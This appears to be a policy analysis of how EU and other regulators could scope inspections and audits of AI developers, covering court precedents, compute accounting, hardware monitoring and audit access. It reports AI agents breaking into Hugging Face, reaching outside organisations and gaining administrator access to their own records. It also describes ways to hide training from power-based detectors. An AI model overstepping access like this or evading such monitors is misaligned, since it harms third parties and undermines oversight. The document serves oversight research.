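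If the Commission had reasonable grounds for only part of an inspection decision, the EU courts can annul the rest, as the General Court did in *Nexans*. In January 2009 the Commission inspected Nexans, a French cable manufacturer, under a decision that covered electric cables in general. The court found in 2012 that the Commission had reasonable grounds for suspicion only about high-voltage undersea and underground cables, and annulled the decision for all other cables. The Commission still fined Nexans and other manufacturers over the high-voltage cables in 2014.

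The courts set looser limits on geography. On appeal in 2014, the Court of Justice allowed inspectors to look at documents about projects outside Europe, because the suspected cartel was probably worldwide and those documents might help to explain it. If the AI Office could inspect a developer's Dublin office, the same reasoning might let it read a document there about work in California, as long as the document related to the inspection's stated subject.

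### Deutsche Bahn and the second complaint

The *Deutsche Bahn* case concerned what inspectors knew before they arrived. The Commission suspected the German railway group of giving its own subsidiaries unfair discounts on electricity for trains. A competitor had also complained that DUSS, a subsidiary that ran freight terminals, discriminated against rivals. The Commission's first inspection decision covered only the electricity prices, but the Commission told its officials about the DUSS complaint before they went in.

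On 29 March 2011, 32 officials arrived at offices in Berlin, Frankfurt and Mainz. They searched paper files and used about 90 keywords to search emails and other electronic documents. In Mainz they found documents about the freight terminals. The Commission then adopted a second inspection decision, about DUSS, and served it on the company on 31 March, during the first inspection. A third inspection, also about DUSS, followed in July.

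Deutsche Bahn challenged all three decisions. The General Court upheld them in 2013 and accepted that the Commission had good reasons to give its officials background information. It pointed out that only four of the about 1,000 documents they had copied concerned DUSS. It also thought that inspectors sometimes have to search widely because they lack technical knowledge of the industry. The Commission said its officials had searched for "NBS", one of the disputed keywords, because they did not understand the abbreviation and wanted to find out whether it related to electricity.

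The Court of Justice disagreed about the briefing. In its June 2015 ruling, quoted in Chillin'Competition's *On dawn raids and the ECJ's Judgment in Deutsche Bahn* (2015), it held that any information given to inspectors must relate solely to the subject of their inspection. The Commission may open a new inquiry if officials happen to find evidence of another infringement. But these officials had known about the second complaint beforehand and then took documents outside the inspection's stated subject. Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court, thought the only plausible explanation for the briefing was that the Commission wanted the officials to look out for evidence of another infringement.

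The Court annulled the second and third inspection decisions because information irregularly gathered in the first inspection had partly prompted them, as Competition Intelligence's *Court of Justice rules in Deutsche Bahn* (2015) explains. Under *Roquette Frères*, the annulment prevented the Commission from using evidence from those two inspections against Deutsche Bahn. The first inspection decision stood, and the Commission closed the electricity case by accepting commitments from the company, according to Chillin'Competition.

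As Chillin'Competition points out, the Commission could have avoided the annulments by naming both suspicions in one decision or adopting two decisions at the start. The Court objected to officials having a second subject that the company had not been told about and could not challenge, not to the inspection having two subjects.

### What these rulings could mean for the AI Office

*Deutsche Bahn* could be a particular problem for the AI Office because the office supervises both models and systems. It might receive the evaluator's report about the unfinished test while preparing to inspect the same developer's Dublin office over a chatbot that fails to tell users it is an AI. If it briefed the inspectors about her report and they returned with emails about the test, the developer could argue that they had been looking for evidence on a second subject from the start.

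In competition law, the Commission's simplest remedy is to name both subjects in the decision. That would probably not be possible here, because Article 75a covers the chatbot but does not seem to cover the test of the model. The AI Office could instead send an Article 91 request about the test and keep the report from the inspectors. If the inspectors still found evidence of the unfinished test by chance, the AI Office could use it as a reason to send such a request. Article 75a permits officials to use what they collect for the purposes of the whole AI Act, including the duties for models.

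Under *Nexans*, officials who suspected a problem with one product and wanted to inspect several would need grounds for each, or evidence of something the products shared, such as the same faulty filter. But the General Court also remarked in *Deutsche Bahn* that an inspection might cover all of a company's conduct, especially if the company had only a few activities. That remark could support a very broad inspection of a small developer whose only business was a chatbot, but it would be less persuasive for a company the size of Google.

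These cases concern physical inspections. The courts may allow more latitude for written requests, which intrude less on a company, but such requests still need a clear purpose. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long competition questionnaire because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. Article 91 does not require a suspicion, so the ruling may not fully apply, but a developer could use it to challenge a request with a generic purpose such as "checking compliance with the AI Act".

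### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first binding information requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests, the first of which covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly said they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

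The second group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Officials asked them for the summaries and for details of how they complied with EU copyright law. The selection resembles that for a programmed inspection, since the same criteria applied to every company.

During tests over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen discussed such incidents with the scientific panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A few days later, at a summit in Dublin, she confirmed that the AI Office had sent both companies information requests.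 Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, adds that officials had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

Some coverage, including Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), described this as an investigation, which was probably premature. Virkkunen's description of the requests, which mentioned security, external evaluation and monitoring, closely matches the general questions from August. The specific questions about incidents seem to have come later. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent them to both companies on Friday 6 November, while it was still analysing the replies to the earlier requests. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are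 also possible.

The incidents have prompted a dispute over whether the Act applies at all. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico suggests that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

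The answer would also affect the evaluator. If the developer had released her model in Europe, the AI Office could reasonably ask about the tests that preceded the release, because Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the developer had kept the model for internal research and nothing had escaped, the official's interpretation would seem to put the unfinished test outside the AI Office's authority. The Act still covers some activity before release, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

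The November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned about some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. An information request can't solve that problem, because a developer can hand over only what its staff know or its systems have recorded.

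## Limiting an audit of training runs and compute

Training a large model can use thousands of chips for months, and the cluster's software automatically records much of the process. Inspectors can therefore reconstruct a training run more easily than a meeting. It is harder to say where one run ends and another begins, so if an order gives officials access only to "the training run", they and the developer may disagree about what that covers.

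### What a training run leaves behind

The records sit in several systems, and different teams often look after them:

- Job-scheduler entries. The scheduler is the program that assigns chips to each piece of work. It logs who submitted a job, how many chips the job received, when it started and stopped, and whether it crashed.
- Code versions. Engineers keep a dated history of the training code, so an inspector can find the version and settings that a particular job used.
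- Data manifests, which list the files that the model trained on.
- Checkpoints, with the time at which the cluster saved each one.
- Loss curves, which plot the model's prediction errors during training. A sudden jump may mark a restart or a change of data.
- Test results, both from quick automatic tests during training and from the longer safety tests in the developer's framework.

Comparing these records can reveal gaps that no single record would. Suppose the scheduler assigned 20,000 chips to a job for three weeks, but the developer has no checkpoints from those weeks. The job may not have been training, or somebody may have deleted the checkpoints or saved them elsewhere. An inspector who had only the checkpoints would not know that anything was missing.

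Honest organisations also have gaps in their computing records. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports the computing used in its own experiments on AI auditing. In one experiment, no accounting record survived for eight of the 1,280 scheduled tasks. The tasks that produced the results used about 1,930 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for an hour). Failed, cancelled and superseded attempts used another 449, or 19 percent of the total. In a second experiment, failed attempts used less than 0.1 percent. These were small university experiments, and the researchers had no reason to hide anything, so a missing log or some unexplained chip use is weak evidence of concealment.

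Inspectors could also check the records by repeating part of a run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals in which a developer regularly saves checkpoints of the model's weights and records which data it used. A verifier then loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and checks whether the result is consistent with the next checkpoint. This needs very deep access, but only to a few segments of one run, and the verifier could repeat the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Ansari judges that these methods still need research before regulators could rely on them.

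### Where a run begins and ends

When a training run is going badly, engineers stop it, return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different settings, so a run may not be one continuous process. Several runs may share a cluster and most of their code. Developers also train one large base model, then train further versions of it to answer questions, write software or act as agents.

Lawmakers have to decide which computation counts towards a compute threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that researchers disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also later improvements and the computation a model performs when people use it. California's SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other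 material changes by the developer. A base model that took 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall below the state's threshold of 10^26, but would cross it if the developer used another 0.6 × 10^26 to improve the model.

A developer can also produce a powerful model with a small final run. Ansari summarises several methods, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified as loopholes in compute thresholds. The developer might fine-tune an already strong model, train a new model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), or enlarge a model after training a smaller version below the threshold. It might also have the finished model do more calculation each time it answers a question. An inspector who could see only the final run would miss much of what made the model capable.

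### Ways to draw the limit

An order could tie inspectors to a run, a model, a period or a cluster, and each limit would leave something out.

| Limit | What inspectors could examine | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Its scheduler entries, code, data, checkpoints and tests | The base model it started from, later models built on it, and any run that nobody has named |
| One model and its descendants | Every version trained from the same weights, with its tests | Models that learned from its outputs without using its weights, and abandoned runs |
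| A period | Everything the developer trained or tested between two dates | Earlier decisions that shaped the work, and later changes to the records |
| One cluster | Every job on those machines | Work on other clusters, including the rest of the same run |

Limiting the audit by training run would probably be too narrow for the evaluator's unfinished test. Later versions of the model may retain any ability the missing questions would have revealed, and customers may be using those versions instead of the one in the complaint.

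But limiting an audit to "the model and its descendants" could still cover every model the company makes, if the developer trained all six from one base model and the unfinished test concerned that base model. The judge or official who approved the order might not realise this. Officials could request a family tree of the models before they settle the scope, then ask for the test records of every descendant but the weights of only the model in the complaint.

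Limiting an audit to a set period suits an allegation about deadlines, such as a claim that managers cut tests short before a spring launch. But the audit would also expose unrelated research from the same months.

Restricting an audit to a particular cluster is the easiest limit to write into a warrant, because a cluster has an address, but it is also the easiest to evade. Engineers can copy a checkpoint to another cluster and continue training there. An order could let inspectors follow a checkpoint to any cluster where the developer used it next, but not examine the other jobs there.

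### Totals for every cluster, contents of none

In another hypothetical complaint about the same developer, an engineer reports that the company trained a large model without telling regulators, but she does not know the model's name or which cluster it was trained on. No order could limit inspectors to that run, because nobody can identify it. If inspectors examined only the cluster where she works, they might find nothing and wrongly conclude that she was mistaken.

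Officials would need to check every cluster, but not in detail. They could begin with the number of chips, the hours each job used them, and the developer's description of each large job, none of which requires access to training data, code or weights.

To investigate a complaint that one released model is more dangerous than the developer claims, inspectors might need that model's weights, or a way to run tests on them. They would have little reason to see usage totals for the company's other work.

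### Calculating the unexplained compute

To look for the hidden run, officials could estimate how much calculation the developer's chips performed and subtract what the developer has declared:

Total calculation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

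Suppose the developer's two clusters contain 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 30,000 of them in the rented cluster. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second per chip for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations and that large training runs rarely use. Without sparsity, the peak is half as high, about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so an official who used the listed figure would double the estimate. At 40 percent utilisation, the 100,000 chips would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds).

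The developer says it used 1.6 × 10^26 for declared training and 0.9 × 10^26 to answer customers' requests, which makes 2.5 × 10^26 altogether. The remainder depends heavily on the utilisation figure:

| Average utilisation | Total (10^26 FLOP) | Declared (10^26 FLOP) | Unexplained (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 35% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 32.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

All of these utilisation figures are plausible. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s. Within that range, the unexplained amount would vary from about 0.4 × 10^26 to 0.8 × 10^26. Chips usually achieve less of their peak speed when answering customers' requests than in training, so an average of 40 percent for both kinds of work may be too high. If some of the training used 8-bit arithmetic, however, the peak speed for that part would be twice as high.

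Each percentage point of utilisation here equals about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so an error of 1.3 points could hide a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or suggest one that never happened. For a run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the error would have to be 13 points. This method might therefore expose a hidden run large enough to fall under the American laws, but it is far too imprecise to find one just above the EU's threshold.

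Officials could avoid some of this uncertainty by counting chip-hours. The two clusters had 216 million chip-hours available over the 90 days, and the time assigned to jobs plus the idle time should add up to that number, whatever the utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, the unexplained 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 40 million chip-hours, or nearly 19,000 chips running for the whole period. The rented cluster could hold all of those chips, so an inspection that left it out might miss the entire hidden run.

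Even then, 40 million unexplained chip-hours would not prove that the run existed. They are about 19 percent of the total, the same share that failed and superseded attempts used in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, and a large developer's share might be much lower or higher than a university group's. The discrepancy would justify asking for a list of every job that used more than, say, 5,000 chips for a week. Unexplained jobs on that list would be much better evidence for expanding the inspection.

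Matching totals do not prove that a developer has declared every training run, because the developer supplied the figures and could have disguised a run as customer use. Officials could compare the declared customer use with billing records, but staff also use models internally, and that use may not be billed. Officials would also need to ask how the developer measured utilisation, since understating it would help conceal a training run.

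### Checking clusters from outside

Sensors could make such checks less dependent on the developer's own figures. In most large training runs, the chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, and with an operator who did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It needed only two power-meter readings a second.

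Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to hide a run. Only one worked. Varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. The results are encouraging, but the detection method still needs testing in a real data centre that is busy with other work.

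Another method measures the current supplied to the chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm about anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short periods that contained prohibited training, and detected all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated training with declared work. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a single monitor would produce about 245 false alarms in 90 days, so an alarm alone should not trigger a deeper inspection.

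The more serious weakness is that the detector learns from a recording of permitted work. If the developer secretly trains a model while making that recording, the detector may treat training as normal and miss it later without any sign of a fault. An inspector might therefore need to be present during the recording, even if no inspector visits again.

Officials could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Under the scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a verifier records a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) of all the traffic. The developer must later show that its declared work would have produced the same traffic. The monitoring covers the whole cluster, but the verifier would have to see only the work it decides to check.

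These tools are better suited to ongoing supervision than to investigating complaints about past runs. If the engineer reports a run that ended in March, a sensor installed in April can't detect it. Researchers also haven't settled how much hidden work a power reading could rule out. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper limit but leaves the general question open.

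### Rented clusters

The owner of a rented cluster may be a useful source because it has its own records. According to Ansari, cloud companies already log the type and number of chips each customer uses, the chip-hours, how the chips are connected, and their power and network use, because they need this information to bill customers and detect fraud. Officials could compare these records with the developer's declared totals without asking the cloud company to look at the developer's code or data.

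Software can also use such signals to guess what kind of work a customer is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work. They also become less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers.

A host can report only on its own machines, so officials need to know every host the developer uses. They could ask the developer for a list and check it against invoices. The request to each host should cover only that developer's accounts, since the same building may hold the work of hospitals, banks and rival AI companies. American officials could subpoena each host separately. In the EU, requests under Article 91 of the AI Act go to the model's developer, so the AI Office would probably have to make the developer obtain the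 records from the host.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes ways to enforce American export controls, including audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to customers. It rates these audits as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive.

### Visiting a data centre

Ansari says regulators could carry out physical inspections now, though these take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors at a declared data centre could check chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power and records of large training runs, and look for signs of tampering.

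Avellar and Grunewald describe how officials could visit a site to check whether export-controlled chips are still where the buyer said they would be. The company first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check a random sample of chips against the inventory. This works only with a reliable inventory, which current export rules do not generally require. Because visits are expensive, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk cases or for places where cheaper checks had found something odd.

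What inspectors see on a visit can also be faked. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The suggested precautions are to check visitors' and guides' credentials against the names sent in advance, test whether the machines work, and look for altered stickers.

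When checking for a hidden training run, inspectors would visit mainly to confirm the number of chips in the calculation. A rack looks much the same whether it is training a secret model or answering customers' questions, so they would still need the logs. They could reasonably count a sample of chips in the machine room without seeing any model.

A complaint may also concern a cluster that the developer has never declared, and the totals for the declared clusters could then still match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing a data centre's actual power use with the amount its listed chips should need, which might reveal extra chips in a known building. To find a separate building, officials could use suppliers' records, satellite or infrared images and visits to suspicious sites, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)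 proposes for international agreements. An employee who can name the landlord or electricity supplier could save officials most of that work.

### How closely to examine one model

If the complaint concerns a particular model, officials have to decide how much access to it they need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model and see its outputs will miss too much. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so rare failures may never appear in testing. Such auditors also can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the test questions could adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the fault.

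White-box access lets auditors calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, while black-box auditors would mostly have to search by trial and error. White-box auditors can also fine-tune the model to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues add a separate category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. This category matters most for the evaluator's complaint because it would cover the log of the unfinished test.

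Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur took a somewhat different position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it exposes fewer secrets and works for any type of model. They left open when auditors need more. The two papers are compatible, but neither measured how much each extra level of access would help.

Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, tried to measure it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied three resources. The first was access, which ranged from a model's final answer to its numerical scores and then to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. The second was the number of queries, and the third was the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing capacity. They ran each combination 64 times.

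| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a developer that reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a language model's lies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

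In the fairness task, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. It makes sense that deeper access helped little, because the gap between the groups is a property of the model's outputs. An auditor with 100 queries and a large probe could do well without seeing inside the model, so data and computing capacity could replace deeper access.

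More queries and larger probes could not replace deeper access to the model when the developer manipulated the answers. Goyal and colleagues scored how well the probes separated honest from dishonest responses, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. With only the model's final answers, the probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the model's numerical score raised the average by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the auditor had access to more than the final answer.

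For lies, one hidden layer provided nearly all the benefit. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with no hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while probes with one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the largest probes, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.88 on a Mistral model, compared with 0.85 for 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. On a Qwen model, the scores were 0.88 and 0.98 respectively. A regulator therefore could not safely assume that the level of access needed for one company's model would be right for another's.

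The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie the results for two of the models were no better than guessing. More data often made this worse, probably because the probes had learned details of the original test. Deep access to a model is therefore of limited value to an auditor who has prepared for the wrong problem.

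The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and the third used an existing set of test conversations, so regulators should not copy these numbers directly into a regulation. The results do support asking officials to state the question they want to answer before they choose how deep their access should go, much as the EU's rules for model evaluations already require. Officials who want to repeat the unfinished test could start with the model's outputs. They have a much better reason to ask for the model's internals if they suspect that the developer is substituting answers from a safer model.

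The time allowed and the questions agreed in advance can restrict an audit as much as the level of access. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation that followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report METR published. Such investigators might learn from records what the agents had done, but without access to the model they could not test whether it would do the same thing again.

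## Limiting an audit of safety processes

The evaluator's complaint is partly about a model, but she also says that a manager approved a test nobody had finished. An inspector cannot check that claim by examining the model's weights, and has to find out what several people did, in what order, and what each of them knew.

### Following one decision from rule to release

Because developers revise their safety frameworks, an inspector would start with the version that applied on the day of the sign-off and then trace the decision forward.

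| Step | Record | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Framework in force that day | Whether it required this test, in full, before release |
| Plan | Questions, scoring rules, expected running time | Whether the planned test would satisfy the rule |
| Test | Cluster log and raw outputs | Whether the job finished, and which checkpoint it tested |
| Result | Report to the manager | Whether it matches the outputs and mentions any gaps |
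| Sign-off | Approval entry and attachments | Who approved the test, and what they had seen |
| Release | Deployment record | Whether the released model is the tested one, and whether approval came first |

Suppose the test plan had 1,000 questions and the test stopped after 400. If the report gave a score without mentioning the other 600, its writer may have misled the manager. If the report did mention them, the manager knowingly approved an incomplete test. If the company released the model the day before the manager signed, the approval made no difference, and the inspector should ask who else can release a model without approval.

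Some gaps have innocent explanations. The team may have run the missing questions the next morning as a separate job, so the inspector should search the log for later tests of the same checkpoint. The framework may also allow exceptions, and a record should then show who granted one and why. If the framework requires only "appropriate" testing, the inspector has little to compare with the log.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors also repeat a sample of a developer's internal tests, to check whether staff ran them as described. That would show whether the score on the 400 questions was genuine. The auditors could then use statistical signatures, which help identify a model, to confirm that customers are using the version that staff tested.

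### Comparing the records with interviews

A record that someone approved a test at 5.40 pm may not show that everyone had already agreed on the release that morning. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff in several departments to learn how decisions are made in practice rather than on paper.

It makes sense for the inspector to secure the records first. She can then ask the manager what he read before signing, and compare his answer with the time he opened the report. If he says an earlier test had already covered the missing questions, she can look for that test. She should also ask staff who had no part in the complaint to describe a normal sign-off. They may describe the same shortcut without realising it breaks a rule.

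Employees may be less frank if a manager is listening. METR has proposed that developers let outside evaluators interview staff privately, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### Sampling other decisions

Suppose the same manager approved 60 other tests in the past year. The inspector does not need to examine all of them. If *k* of the *N* tests are incomplete and she picks *n* at random, her chance of finding at least one incomplete test is 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

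| Tests sampled, out of 60 | Chance of finding one if 6 are incomplete | Chance of finding one if 2 are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 31% |
| 20 | 92% | 56% |
| 30 | 99% | 75% |

A sample of 20 tests would probably reveal habitual lapses, but it could easily miss a second isolated one. The inspector could improve her chances of finding it by choosing tests from the weeks before a launch, when the pressure to finish was greatest. But she could not then treat the failure rate in those weeks as the rate for the whole year.

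She should also sample in both directions. Tracing approvals back to their tests would expose approvals with no proper test behind them. Tracing tests in the cluster log to their approvals would expose tests that staff ran but never reported, perhaps because the results were bad.

### When one missed step points to a wider failure

Checking a few tests that other managers approved would help auditors explain why this one was unfinished. If gaps appear only in tests approved by the same manager, the problem is probably his own conduct. If they appear before every launch, no matter who signed, a more likely cause is the deadlines, which someone more senior set. If every gap involves the same testing software, the software may be at fault.

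A single case can sometimes tell an inspector about the whole company. If the approval system accepted a sign-off with no results attached, it would presumably accept one for any of the six models. This shows that the company lacked a basic safeguard, though it doesn't prove that anyone else submitted approvals without results. An inspector could confirm the flaw by submitting a dummy approval, without opening another model's records.

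A complaint like this makes an audit harder to limit than a complaint about one model does. Officials can list a model's versions and descendants, but a sign-off procedure applies to every model, and the people who run it discuss several models in the same email thread or meeting. The inspector also has to ask why the manager hurried, which leads her to the people who set the launch date and to the commercial plans behind it.

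Brundage and colleagues would audit a company's practices as a whole, to avoid judging it by one part. That suits an auditor whom the developer has invited, but a regulator with one complaint may have no grounds for such a broad audit. A narrower order could name the step in the process, the people and the dates, and limit how many other decisions inspectors may sample. If the complaint were about one manager's sign-offs, for example, the order might cover his from the past year plus 20 by his colleagues. Inspectors could not read emails about commercial plans unless they concerned one of those sign-offs.

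### The outside investigation at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of how much such terms matter. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly. OpenAI brought in the outside investigators voluntarily and negotiated the terms with them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms every term that Goyal and colleagues list and adds important detail.

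| Term | METR's account |
|---|---|
| Three investigators | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on contract to METR |
| Six days at OpenAI's offices | Both sides planned two days, and OpenAI then invited the team back twice |
| Seven agreed questions | Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations; OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed |
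| No queries to the main model | OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model |
| Redaction of non-public information | OpenAI had this right, but agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms in general |

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for records, and OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions, then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also gave the investigators a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged.

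METR used the messages to check whether the transcripts were complete. The team picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. At first it found transcripts for only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

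Earlier in August, METR had asked for broader data. OpenAI preferred to continue with what the team already had because collecting more would take a long time, and METR agreed on the condition that it could describe the gap. After the 30 percent result, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts found by a simple search that METR could understand. The team already had some of them. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and concluded that they now had a little over 90 percent of the activity.

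METR praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming, so there is no reason to think they were hiding the other 70 percent. That makes the episode more worrying for a regulator, because a cooperative company searching its own files still missed most of what mattered. An inspector who asks for a manager's sign-offs could run a similar check by picking random entries from the cluster log and seeing whether the developer has produced the matching paperwork.

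OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but it copied the message records on 20 July. It has said that agents had obtained administrator access to the system holding those records by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that anyone or anything had altered the records in a way that mattered, but it could not rule this out because it had no transcripts from the week after 13 July. An order that limits inspectors to the dates of a suspected violation should therefore let them check what happened to the evidence afterwards.

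The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. METR took no payment, but it used an estimated $400,000 of free credits to have one of OpenAI's models read the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read in the time available. That model made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the team.

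### What the investigators could and could not conclude

Under these terms, METR could identify the models involved, reconstruct the order of events, and describe how the agents had reasoned and worked together, though it called its answers preliminary. The agreed scope did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

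Most of an audit of safety processes would fall within those exclusions. METR's report has a good deal of information about what the agents did, but very little about who at OpenAI had approved the experiment or whether that person had followed the company's framework. METR had proposed a much broader investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would have looked for the training runs that caused the misbehaviour and judged whether the planned remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

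If METR is right, OpenAI's redactions affected the report's detail more than its findings. The private version quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, but nobody outside the two organisations can check this.

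METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and said that this had influenced their judgement in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this, because it would depend less on developers' invitations.

### Four levels of assurance

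Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors could rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to convey this, with each level adding to the access auditors have at the one before.

| Level | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Several versions of one system, through queries; a few internal documents and interviews, over weeks or a few months | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
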